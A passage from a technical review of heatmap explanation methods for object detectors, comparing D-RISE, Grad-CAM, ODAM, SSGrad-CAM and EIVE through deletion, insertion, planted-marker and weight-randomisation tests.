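| DETR, COCO | 0.535 / 0.311 | 0.794 / 0.154 | 0.839 / 0.149 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.648 / 0.293 | 0.860 / 0.166 | 0.867 / 0.152 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.610 / 0.236 | 0.766 / 0.185 | 0.704 / 0.181 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.684 / 0.276 | 0.823 / 0.188 | 0.783 / 0.206 |

D-RISE beats Grad-CAM in every comparison, so Grad-CAM's poor results are not limited to YOLOv3. But Grad-CAM++ has a better insertion score than D-RISE on both PASCAL VOC rows, and a better deletion score on one of them, even though the shared measure favors D-RISE. When Yamauchi and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the predicted class, for Faster R-CNN on COCO, D-RISE still scored 0.864 on insertion against Grad-CAM's 0.627, so the shared measure can't explain the whole gap between those two methods.

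It matters more for VX-CODE, Yamauchi and colleagues' method. VX-CODE starts from an empty image and keeps adding whichever patch raises the similarity most, which comes close to optimising the insertion score directly. For the deletion score, it uses a separate map, built by removing patches. It scores 0.904 on insertion and 0.053 on deletion for DETR on COCO, but good scores are expected from a method that searches for them.

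Petsiuk and colleagues also ran a user study. They took 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and its smaller, less accurate version had detected correctly, and asked 32 online workers which detector's D-RISE map was better. The workers preferred the map from the more accurate detector in 50.2% of answers and the other in 27.4%. They could not know which parts of the image either detector had used, so their answers reflect how plausible the maps looked.

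### Moving the marker

The planted-marker experiment doesn't depend on the similarity measure or on an annotator's outline. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a blue dot on the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box in COCO and a yellow dot on the top-right corner of every stop sign's box. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs. On images without dots, average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, fell by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. The other classes were unaffected.

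When they moved the dot well away from a hydrant, it could make the detector report a second hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE's map for this false hydrant highlighted the dot. When they put the dot inside the box of a real hydrant, it made the predicted box narrower. In another photograph, a yellow dot caused the detector to report a blue sign as a stop sign. The map for that false detection highlighted the dot, but the map for the real stop sign nearby did not.

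A heatmap that highlights a known cause is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than one that agrees with a bounding box. When heat falls on an ordinary hydrant, we have to assume that the detector used the hydrant. With the false hydrant, the experimenters knew before they looked at any heatmap that the dot had triggered the detection, because they had put it there and seen the output change. A method that simply coloured in objects would have been unlikely to pick out the dot.

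The average maps support the same conclusion. Petsiuk and colleagues aligned and averaged the maps for all detections of a class, and the average for hydrants had a hot spot in the top-left corner. That corner of a hydrant's box is usually background, so the spot would alert a developer who didn't know about the dots.

However, Petsiuk and colleagues report only examples and averages, not how often the heat landed on the dot, and they show no Grad-CAM maps for the biased detector. In one example, the detector labeled a hydrant as a bottle after the dot was moved. They attribute this error to the dot in the figure's caption, but to the bottle-like shape of the hydrant's top in the main text. Nobody knows how much the detector relied on the dot for the hydrants it found correctly, though the modest fall in accuracy suggests that it still relied mostly on the hydrant.

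The test has a further gap, because a coloured dot is conspicuous and a method that highlights anything conspicuous would pass. Ruling this out requires a second detector, trained without dots, whose maps for the same marked photographs should not highlight the dot.

### Later tests with planted cues

Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, included such a control. Hogan put a marker at the centre of every car's box in VisDrone, a set of drone photographs, and trained one YOLOv5 detector on the marked images and another on the originals. To explain the detections, Hogan used KernelSHAP, which estimates each image segment's average contribution by hiding random combinations of segments. Unlike D-RISE, KernelSHAP can assign negative values.

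For one marked car, the biased detector's map was strongly positive on the marker. The control detector's map was highest on the bumper and roof and slightly negative on the marker. When Hogan removed the marker, the biased detector classified the car as a van. This pair is better evidence than any single map because the photograph was the same and only the training differed.

On a random tenth of the test images, Hogan found that the hottest point fell on the marker in 92% of cases. The hottest segment overlapped the marker with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 70% of cases for large and medium-sized cars, but in only 52% for cars under 27 pixels across.

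The 92% hit rate is less impressive than it looks, because the marker sat in the middle of the box, where the box-centred blob suggested earlier as a control would also hit it. A hit rate for the control detector would have settled whether the marker's position explains the result, but Hogan doesn't give one. The thesis also contains a Grad-CAM method for YOLOv5, which Hogan did not try on the biased detector. That method's maps for confident detections already concentrated near the middle of the object, so a central marker would have been a poor test of it.

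Yamauchi and colleagues put their marker outside the box, which makes the test harder and more relevant to context such as the tap. They trained DETR on seven PASCAL VOC classes. In about 70% of the images, they placed a square just beyond the upper-right corner of each object's box. The other images contained the same kinds of objects without squares or annotations, so those objects counted as background during training. Average precision was 83.4 on marked test images and 34.7 on unmarked ones, so this detector depended on its marker far more than the one in the hydrant experiment did. The square was the same for all seven classes, so the detector still had to use the object to determine its class.

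A faithful map should therefore mark both the square and the object. The scores below are averages over the seven classes, with 50 detections per class. ODAM is Zhao and Chan's gradient method.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.485 | 0.094 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.566 | 0.085 |
| D-RISE | 0.686 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.713 | 0.019 |
| VX-CODE | 0.867 | 0.036 |

D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ have the best deletion scores, but in the examples that Yamauchi and colleagues show, both mark little except the square. Removing the square destroys the detection, so a map that finds only the square can score well on deletion. Insertion is harder because restoring the square alone does not bring back the detection of an aeroplane. D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ score much worse on insertion than VX-CODE, whose maps include both the square and the aeroplane.

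D-RISE's random masks are a likely reason that it leaves out most of the aeroplane. A mask that hides half the image usually leaves plenty of a large aeroplane visible but often hides a small square completely. Whether the detection survives then depends mostly on the square, and the aeroplane's contribution hardly shows. A method can therefore pass the marker test of Petsiuk and colleagues and still leave out most of the object.

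None of these studies varied how reliably the cue appeared with the object. *Global Saliency* (2019) proposes doing so for classifiers, using ink marks as the cue. A sound heatmap method should put more heat on the ink, on average, as the correlation between ink and label in the training data gets stronger. The same test on a detector would measure heat at several correlation strengths, whereas the existing experiments each measure it at only one.

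### Missed and mistaken detections

When the detector misses an object, such as the backpack described earlier, the user supplies a box and label, and D-RISE finds the raw prediction closest to them in each masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that if the map has no relevant hot region, the network never learned the necessary features.

If the similarity of the best match to a missed backpack ranges only from 0.05 to 0.10 across the masks, rescaling the map will hide how small that difference is. The best match may also come from a neighbouring object's box. Anyone using D-RISE to explain a missed object should therefore report the similarity values alongside the map.

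Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient methods can't explain missed objects because there is no detection to backpropagate from. This is true of the final output, but YOLOv3 produces thousands of raw predictions whether or not it reports a backpack, and a programmer could backpropagate from the one that best fits the drawn box.

When a detection is wrong, D-RISE can make one map for the detector's answer and another for the correct one. Subtracting one map from the other shows where they differ. In one photograph, the difference was largest on an umbrella's handle, which had stretched the predicted box. In another, the surroundings of a television seemed to have led the detector to call it a microwave.

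Hogan tried a similar comparison with a known cause. A marker placed on a bus made the biased detector call it a car, and the map for the correct label, "bus", was negative on the marker. Hogan also asked why the detector had called an unmarked car a van. The map for "car" pointed to the place where the marker would have been, but this is harder to interpret because hiding that place only hides a piece of the roof.

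### D-MFPP and D-CRISP

Later methods keep D-RISE's weighting and change the masks. Andres and colleagues introduced D-MFPP, which cuts the photograph into segments of similar colour at several scales and hides random sets of segments. They tested it on the two robot datasets described earlier, one with 18 test images and the other with seven. YOLOv8's standard software returns only the highest-scoring class for each box, so they replaced D-RISE's similarity score with IoU times confidence.

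With 500 masks, D-MFPP had a better D-Deletion score than D-RISE on both datasets (0.051 against 0.070, and 0.071 against 0.078). With 10,000 masks, D-RISE had the better score on both. These differences are probably mostly noise. On the first dataset, D-MFPP's score worsened from 0.051 to 0.068 when the number of masks rose from 500 to 1,000, and most of the gaps between the methods are smaller than that change.

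*D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) reports a much larger comparison on YOLOv8 and the 5,000 COCO validation images. D-CRISP mixes the two kinds of mask, and the version below uses 25% random and 75% segment masks.

| Method | Masks | D-Deletion | D-Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.228 | 0.831 | 0.911 |
| D-RISE | 500 | 0.255 | 0.802 | 0.736 |
| D-MFPP | 5,000 | 0.118 | 0.858 | 0.984 |
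| D-MFPP | 500 | 0.137 | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| D-CRISP | 5,000 | 0.119 | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| D-CRISP | 500 | 0.139 | 0.850 | 0.915 |

D-MFPP with 500 masks beats D-RISE with 5,000 on all three scores, using roughly a tenth of the detector runs. The size of the gain depends on how the scores are averaged. People make up about 30% of the detections, and when Andres and Del Ser gave every class equal weight, D-RISE's D-Deletion score improved to 0.101, compared with 0.075 for D-MFPP and 0.071 for D-CRISP.

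Some of the gain may come from the photograph rather than the detector. Segments follow visible edges, so a map built from them tends to take on the outline of an object, which helps in the pointing game. Song and colleagues found that solid patches have an advantage in removal tests, and these maps may benefit from it too. A planted marker would help separate these effects from faithfulness, but neither study used one.

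D-CRISP's main practical advantage over D-MFPP is that its masks can be reused. Generating 5,000 random masks took about 78 seconds, but the same set works for every photograph, whereas segment masks have to be made again for each one. The detector still has to run once per mask.

Segment-based maps can also mislead. In one example, the detector found a person reflected in a mirror, and the reflection filled less than about a third of the glass. The segment-based maps tended to highlight the entire mirror, while D-RISE's map concentrated on the head. Andres and Del Ser consider D-RISE's map more meaningful here, but they did not cover the rest of the mirror to test whether the detector had used it.

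## ODAM and heatmaps for a single object

Grad-CAM is much faster than D-RISE, but its heatmaps don't isolate the object the user asked about. In an example from Zhao and Chan, the heatmap for one detected person highlights every person in the photograph.

### How averaging loses the object

In one row of four grid positions from the kitchen photograph, the left cup is at the second position and the right cup is at the fourth. One channel responds to cups and has a value of 5 at both cups. The target is the left cup's class score. Suppose the detector computes this score from the second position alone, with a gradient of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

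| | Counter | Left cup | Counter | Right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel value | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient of the left cup's score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged gradient × value (Grad-CAM) | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Gradient × value at each position | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and applies that weight at every position, so both cups get 1.25 and turn fully red after rescaling. If the user asks about the right cup instead, the gradient of 1 moves to the fourth position, but the average is still 0.25 and the heatmap is identical. When the user asks about the left cup, multiplying the gradient and activation at each position keeps the heat on that cup.

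Real layers have hundreds of channels, so two objects can get different Grad-CAM maps if their scores depend on different channels. The scores of objects that look alike will mostly depend on the same channels.

### ODAM's formula

ODAM, which Zhao and Chan published in 2023, multiplies position by position after smoothing the gradients:

H(p) = max(0, Σₖ g̃ₖ(p) · Aₖ(p))

Here g̃ₖ is the gradient map of channel k after a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the detected object. Zhao and Chan add the blur because raw gradient maps are noisy. Without it, the formula is the same as HiResCAM's.

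The blur can move heat onto a neighbouring object. Suppose it replaces each gradient with half its value plus a quarter of each adjacent gradient. The gradients in the example become 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the map becomes 0, 2.5, 0 and 0, which is still correct. But if the right cup stood beside the left one, at the third position, it would get a heat of 1.25, half as much as the left cup, even though it has no influence on the score. Zhao and Chan report that heat leaks onto neighbouring objects in crowded scenes, though the blur is probably only one cause.

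The target can be the class score or any of the four box values. Most of Zhao and Chan's tests use FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts how far each edge of the box lies from a reference point. A higher value moves the edge outwards, so the map for the right edge highlights what moves that edge to the right. Reversing the sign of the gradient gives a map of what moves the edge inwards, which tends to lie further inside the object. In their examples, class maps are hottest near the middle of the object, and edge maps are hottest near its outermost parts.

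Separate maps can help diagnose errors. FCOS misplaced the right edge of some boxes around surfboards, and the maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one case and the sea horizon in another. Covering the leg and running the detector again would show whether the leg caused the error.

An ODAM map takes about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image on the same detector.

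### SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++

SSGrad-CAM, from 2022, keeps Grad-CAM's average weight wₖ and multiplies the result by a "space map" Sₖ, which shows where the channel's gradients are large:

H(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p) · Sₖ(p)), with Sₖ(p) = |gₖ(p)| / max |gₖ|

In the example with the cups, the space map is 0, 1, 0, 0, so the heatmap is 0, 1.25, 0, 0. After rescaling, it matches the position-by-position result.

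The two formulas differ when a channel has gradients of both signs. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 at two positions, with gradients of 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1 and the space map has values of 1 and 0.33, so SSGrad-CAM gives the second position a third of the heat of the first, even though a stronger feature there would lower the score. Position-by-position multiplication gives 3 and −1, and the negative value then becomes zero.

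Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, replaced the plain average with the weights of Grad-CAM++ because SSGrad-CAM often highlighted only part of an object, such as the area around a teddy bear's nose. The new weights ignore negative gradients, but the space map still uses their absolute values, so the problem with signs remains. Yamauchi derives the weights as the Grad-CAM++ paper does, but adds a mask for the area the detector uses for the box, so the flaws that Lerma and Lucas found in the original derivation probably apply here too.

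### Results with FCOS on COCO

Zhao and Chan scored the methods on COCO's validation images. Deletion and insertion are areas under the detection's confidence curve, in percent. The last row is for a retrained version of the detector, described later in this section.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | In-box energy | Pointing game, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 26.7 |
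| Grad-CAM++ | 92.5 | 36.2 | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 82.6 |
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 | 73.1 | 91.9 |
| ODAM with Odam-Train | 74.5 | 46.7 | 79.6 | 93.3 |

Grad-CAM has higher in-box energy than D-RISE but clearly worse deletion and insertion scores. Ranking the two by in-box energy would therefore favor the map that explains the detection less well. D-RISE's low in-box energy probably comes from the faint background heat that its random masks produce.

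ODAM's in-box energy is more than four times D-RISE's, but its deletion score is only 0.7 points better. Its insertion score is 7 points better. Some of that lead may come from the choice of score, because the test tracks confidence, which ODAM's maps explain, while D-RISE's maps explain a similarity that includes the box's position. The comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues had the opposite bias.

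Zhao and Chan scored only objects that the detector had located almost perfectly, with an IoU above 0.9 between its box and the annotated one. These are probably mostly clear, unobstructed objects, for which the detector needs context least. The results may not hold for half-hidden objects or weak detections.

D-RISE did far worse on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds in which every object is a person. The hottest point fell inside the right box for 1.5% of its maps, compared with 95.5% of ODAM's. Zhao and Chan point out that class probabilities give D-RISE little information when there are few classes. With one class, the cosine similarity in its matching rule is always 1, even when the confidence changes.

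### Measuring whether a map picks out one object

In-box energy counts heat on a wall and heat on the wrong cup as equally bad. Zhao and Chan therefore define an object discrimination index, which ignores the background:

index = heat inside all other objects / heat inside all objects

Suppose a map for the left cup has heat of 6 on that cup, 3 on the right cup, 1 on the sink and 10 on the background. The index leaves out the background, so it is (3 + 1) / (6 + 3 + 1) = 40%. Lower is better. On COCO, using objects' outlines, the index was 72.7% for Grad-CAM, 66.3% for D-RISE and 19.5% for ODAM. Using boxes instead, ODAM's index rose to 34.8%, partly because boxes overlap, so heat on one object can also fall in its neighbour's box.

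Heat on another object makes the index worse, even if the detector used that object. Yamauchi and colleagues describe a bicycle whose predicted box was wrong because of a person, and suggest that detectors learn to rely on people because training photographs of bicycles often include riders. A faithful map for that bicycle would mark the person and so score worse on the index.

Zhao and Chan also showed people 150 CrowdHuman maps per method and asked them to draw a box around the person they thought the detector had found. The participants were right for 94% of ODAM's maps, 61% of D-RISE's and 14% of Grad-CAM's. ODAM's maps therefore show which detection they belong to, but a plain red rectangle over the predicted box would show this even better.

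A later experiment from the same group changes the image to test whether a heatmap is specific to its target object. Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025), in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, used COCO photographs in which FCOS had found several objects. They removed the hottest pixels in ten steps, each equal to a tenth of the target's box area, and tracked both the target's score and the average score of the other objects. They then restored pixels in the same way. With a good map, these changes should alter the target's score a lot and the others' very little.

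| Method | Target, deletion (lower is better) | Target, insertion (higher is better) | Others, deletion (higher is better) | Others, insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 94.9 | 9.4 | 89.5 | 7.2 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 64.9 | 25.7 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 60.8 | 26.9 | 96.3 | 2.7 |
| ODAM | 61.3 | 46.1 | 96.1 | 3.1 |
| ODAM difference map | 60.7 | 44.3 | 99.0 | 1.6 |

Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as hottest lowered the target's score by an average of 5 points and the other objects' scores by more than 10. The heatmap therefore highlighted pixels that mattered more to the other detections than to the one it was supposed to explain. This is stronger evidence than the index that the heatmap isn't specific to its target, because the test doesn't assume that heat should fall inside the object.

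The difference map in the last row is ODAM's map for one object minus, at each position, the highest value in any other object's map. It shows only the evidence that matters more to this object than to the others. In a photograph of a rider on a horse, the Faster R-CNN maps marked the rider's legs about equally for both, so subtraction cancelled them. A user who saw only the difference map for the horse would not learn that the legs may have contributed to its detection. The software also rescales the maps to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting them, so a weak influence on one object can cancel a strong influence on another.

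### Odam-Train and the loss of context

Odam-Train changes the detector so that its ODAM maps separate objects better. Zhao and Chan add two penalties to the ordinary training loss, both based on the cosine similarity between heatmaps. For each object, they take the map of the best-fitting raw prediction, H*, and compare it with the maps of other raw predictions:

- on the same object, the penalty is −log cos(H*, H), which falls as the maps become more alike
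- on a different object, it is −log(1 − cos(H*, H)), which falls as they become less alike

If the maps for a horse and its rider have a similarity of 0.9, the penalty for different objects is 2.3. At a similarity of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.11. Training therefore strongly penalizes using the same evidence for two objects, whether or not that evidence is useful.

In-box energy rose from 73.1% to 79.6%, but insertion fell from 50.3 to 46.7 and deletion worsened from 72.7 to 74.5, slightly behind D-RISE. The object discrimination index improved only slightly on COCO (34.8% to 34.1%, using boxes) but more on CrowdHuman (56.9% to 51.3%). Zhao and Chan describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and object discrimination, because separating objects well means not using context.

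Their explanation fits the higher in-box energy but does not fully account for the drop in insertion. If the retrained detector ignored context, a map confined to the object would be faithful, and restoring the object should bring the score back quickly. The detector may still use context that its maps no longer show, because training can reduce the map-based penalties by reshaping gradients. Alternatively, since the two insertion scores come from different networks, the retrained one may need more of the image visible before its score rises. Covering everything outside the box and comparing how much confidence each detector loses would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

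The separated maps are useful in Odam-NMS, a modified form of non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps two heavily overlapping boxes if the correlation between their maps is 0.2 or less, and treats boxes that overlap little as duplicates if the correlation is above 0.8. On CrowdHuman, FCOS's average precision rose from 87.8 with ordinary NMS to 89.3 with Odam-NMS and Odam-Train training. Without that training, Odam-NMS gave 87.5 at the same thresholds. The maps must therefore contain information about which person a box belongs to, but this doesn't establish that they show everything the detection depended on.

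### Conflicting results for the gradient methods

Yamauchi compared the same kinds of methods using Faster R-CNN on COCO. The deletion and insertion tests in this comparison measure the probability of the predicted class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | In-box energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 12.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 15.0% |
| D-RISE (1,000 masks) | 0.154 | 0.781 | 11.9% |
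| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 73.7% |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 | 72.6% |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 74.3% |

Grad-CAM++ beats ODAM on both deletion and insertion, although only 15% of its heat lies inside the box, against 74% for ODAM. ODAM and SSGrad-CAM have almost the same in-box energy but very different insertion scores. In this experiment, in-box energy indicates whether a method produces maps for single objects, but it is a poor measure of how well the maps rank the evidence.

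Yamauchi and colleagues later found a similar pattern with DETR on COCO, where the insertion score was 0.659 for ODAM, 0.794 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.871 for SSGrad-CAM++. On PASCAL VOC, ODAM scored 0.581, below plain Grad-CAM's 0.610.

These results conflict with those for FCOS, where ODAM was far ahead of Grad-CAM++ in one experiment and of SSGrad-CAM++ in the other. The detectors and the rules for selecting detections differ. It may also matter that SSGrad-CAM++ leads in its own author's tests, while ODAM's big leads on insertion come from the group that developed it.

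### EIVE and maps from attention

DETR-type detectors offer a way to make a map for one object without gradients or masks. In a step called cross-attention, each object query collects information from the image. The network computes how well the query q matches each image position, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to mix the positions' values:

weights = softmax(q · K / √d), result = weights · V

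For each position, K holds a learned vector used for matching, and V holds a learned vector of the content passed on. The vectors have length d. The weights for one query, arranged on the image grid, form a heatmap.

Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, turn these weights into an explanation in three steps:

1. Find the query whose class probability times IoU with the target box is highest in the last decoder layer.
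2. Follow that query back through all six decoder layers and collect its attention map from each. Layers in which the query already predicts the target well get more weight.
3. Compute a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean of the maps, multiply the two and take the square root.

The geometric mean favours places that every layer attends to. With two equally weighted layers, a position with values of 0.4 and 0.4 has a geometric mean of 0.4. A position with values of 0.8 and 0 has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is zero. EIVE could therefore erase a tap if only one layer attended to it while the network was identifying a sink.

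This fusion step greatly changes the localisation scores, even when the detector and its attention weights stay the same. For Deformable DETR, a DETR variant in which each query reads only a few sampled points, a simple average of the layers has an in-box energy of 74.5% on COCO, while EIVE's full fusion has 91.6%.

Xiang and colleagues tested EIVE on five detectors of the DETR family, using correct detections with confidence and IoU above 0.5. The table shows the COCO results for two of these detectors. VPS (visual precision search) is a recent method that tests segments of the image.

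| Method | DETR: insertion | DETR: deletion | DETR: in-box energy | Deformable DETR: insertion | Deformable DETR: deletion | Deformable DETR: in-box energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.966 | 10.8% | 0.087 | 0.464 | 13.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.149 | 0.916 | 13.4% | 0.120 | 0.430 | 13.9% |
| ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 25.7% | 0.273 | 0.332 | 30.1% |
| D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 9.4% | 0.270 | 0.320 | 10.1% |
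| VPS | 0.238 | 0.796 | 17.3% | 0.310 | 0.314 | 21.3% |
| EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 77.4% | 0.387 | 0.321 | 91.6% |

EIVE has the highest in-box energy on all five detectors, at least twice that of any other method. It leads much less consistently on the other measures, with the best class insertion score on three detectors and the best class deletion score only on the original DETR. On Deformable DETR, its in-box energy is nine times D-RISE's, but their deletion scores are nearly equal.

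Other methods did better than EIVE on deletion in two further datasets. Xiang and colleagues suggested that this was because the broader maps of masking methods cover more of the object and its context, so removing the hot regions suppresses more evidence at once. If that is right, EIVE's compact maps leave out some of what the detector uses.

ODAM also ranks above Grad-CAM++ in the table for DETR on COCO, but Yamauchi and colleagues found the reverse for the same detector and dataset. The insertion score for Grad-CAM++ is 0.149 in one study and 0.794 in the other, so the protocols must differ greatly, and the ranking of the gradient methods evidently depends on the protocol.

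EIVE's clearest advantage is speed. It adds 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, compared with about 0.2 seconds for ODAM and 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE with only 2,000 masks.

Xiang and colleagues also trained detectors with a penalty for attention far outside the annotated box. For Deformable DETR at one image size, in-box energy rose from 79.5% to 93.8%, insertion from 0.327 to 0.357 and average precision from 38.2 to 39.6. The rise in in-box energy is expected because the penalty rewards almost the same thing. Insertion also improved, although it fell with Odam-Train, so keeping heat near the object does not always worsen that score. The comparison does not include deletion, which would have shown whether the more compact maps leave out evidence.

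### Whether attention weights are explanations

The objection to treating attention as an explanation comes from language research. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effect on the output. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and that gradient-based rankings are often better predictors.

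A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" disputed how much this proves. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, so their existence does not show that the learned weights are useless as explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to explain models when saliency methods exist, and notes that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. DETR has many attention layers, so neither side's results apply to it directly.

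DETR's attention maps still call for caution, because an attention weight shows how much of a position's value enters the mix, but not how that value affects the score. Suppose a query gives the basin a weight of 0.7 and the tap 0.3, and the later layers turn the basin's value into 0.1 points of "sink" score and the tap's into 2 points. The basin then contributes 0.07 points and the tap 0.6, but the attention map shows the basin as more than twice as hot. The encoder also mixes information between positions before the query reads them, so the value at the basin may contain evidence from the tap.

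Zhao and Chan make a related argument about DETR, that a feature can have a high attention weight without the network using it for the final prediction. In one example, the encoder's attention for a remote control spread over the surrounding bed, while ODAM's map showed much less context. They infer that DETR did not use all of the context it attended to, but ODAM could equally have missed context that DETR used. They also point out that the decoder's attention marks all the extremities of a zebra at once, so it cannot show which part determined which edge of the box. *DExT* likewise prefers gradient-based methods, citing the mixed evidence on attention.

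Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention maps alone often don't show what a decision was based on, and they present EIVE's tracking and fusion across layers as an improvement. However, the fused map still contains only attention weights, without the values or any information about the later layers. Their insertion results show that the maps often find regions that help to restore a detection. To test the weights themselves, they would have to change the attention directly, as Serrano and Smith did with text. They would set a query's attention to the tap to zero, leave the image unchanged and see whether the detector still finds the sink.

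## Tests that scramble the detector's weights

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses nothing from the object detector, so it can't explain any detection. But on the kitchen photograph it would trace the cups, the tap and the sink, and someone shown the result as a heatmap might find it convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge maps with heatmaps for an image classifier and found some of them strikingly similar.

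One proposed test of a heatmap is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and make the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned, because the scrambled network no longer contains any of it.

### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues scramble the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they reset the layer nearest the output, make a new heatmap, then reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In independent randomisation, they reset one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact, to see which layers the heatmap depends on. They compare each new map with the original by rank correlation or by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations,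 notes that some researchers start the cascade from the input layers instead.

In a companion test, the experimenter trains a second network of the same design on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network can learn the training set only by memorising it. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but the networks did no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have been explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

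A faithful heatmap must pass these tests, but passing them is far from enough to show faithfulness. Swapping the hot and cold regions of a faithful heatmap produces a map that changes just as much when the weights change. The swapped map therefore passes too, although it highlights the regions that matter least. A detector's heatmap can also pass without explaining a particular detection. In an image of two cups, a class-level heatmap that highlights both depends on the weights that recognise cups, but it doesn't explain the box around the left one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, accordingly lists a randomisation result and a measure of faithfulness, such as deletion or insertion, as separate items.

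### The 2018 results for classifiers

The largest network in the 2018 study was Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-scrambling test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses the output of guided backpropagation, also failed. However, Guided Grad-CAM had matched the 2016 occlusion test slightly better than any other method, so the two kinds of test can give different results for the same method.

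Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance to edge detection with a tiny network that slides one filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's values and on which of the results around that pixel are positive. In a uniform area, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. Outlines can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

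Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. A bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

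Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. Its maps were among the most similar to the originals, with SSIM scores close to those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps have large cool areas, and SSIM is 1 wherever both maps are uniformly zero.

Another reason is that resetting the layers above the one that supplies the heatmap changes the channel weights in the formula but not the feature maps. In the earlier two-channel example, the weights were 0.5 and −0.5, and only the left side was hot. The table shows the heatmaps that two other pairs of weights would produce after rescaling.

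| Channel weights | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 (original) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the left side is still hottest because channel 1 is strongly active there. A single random draw can leave much of a Grad-CAM map unchanged or reverse it, so a fair test needs several draws.

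### The dispute over scoring

Some of the 2018 failures may be due to the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A heatmap for a trained network should mark the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may well mark it too, so the two maps can look alike through no fault of the method.

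To remove this problem, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. The trained classifier's maps marked the espresso, while the random network's maps marked both photographs. This held for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, which therefore passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate the existing methods. Photographs for detectors usually contain several objects, so they are closer to the paired photographs than to the single digit.

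Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring itself. For two maps A and B, the SSIM of a patch is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

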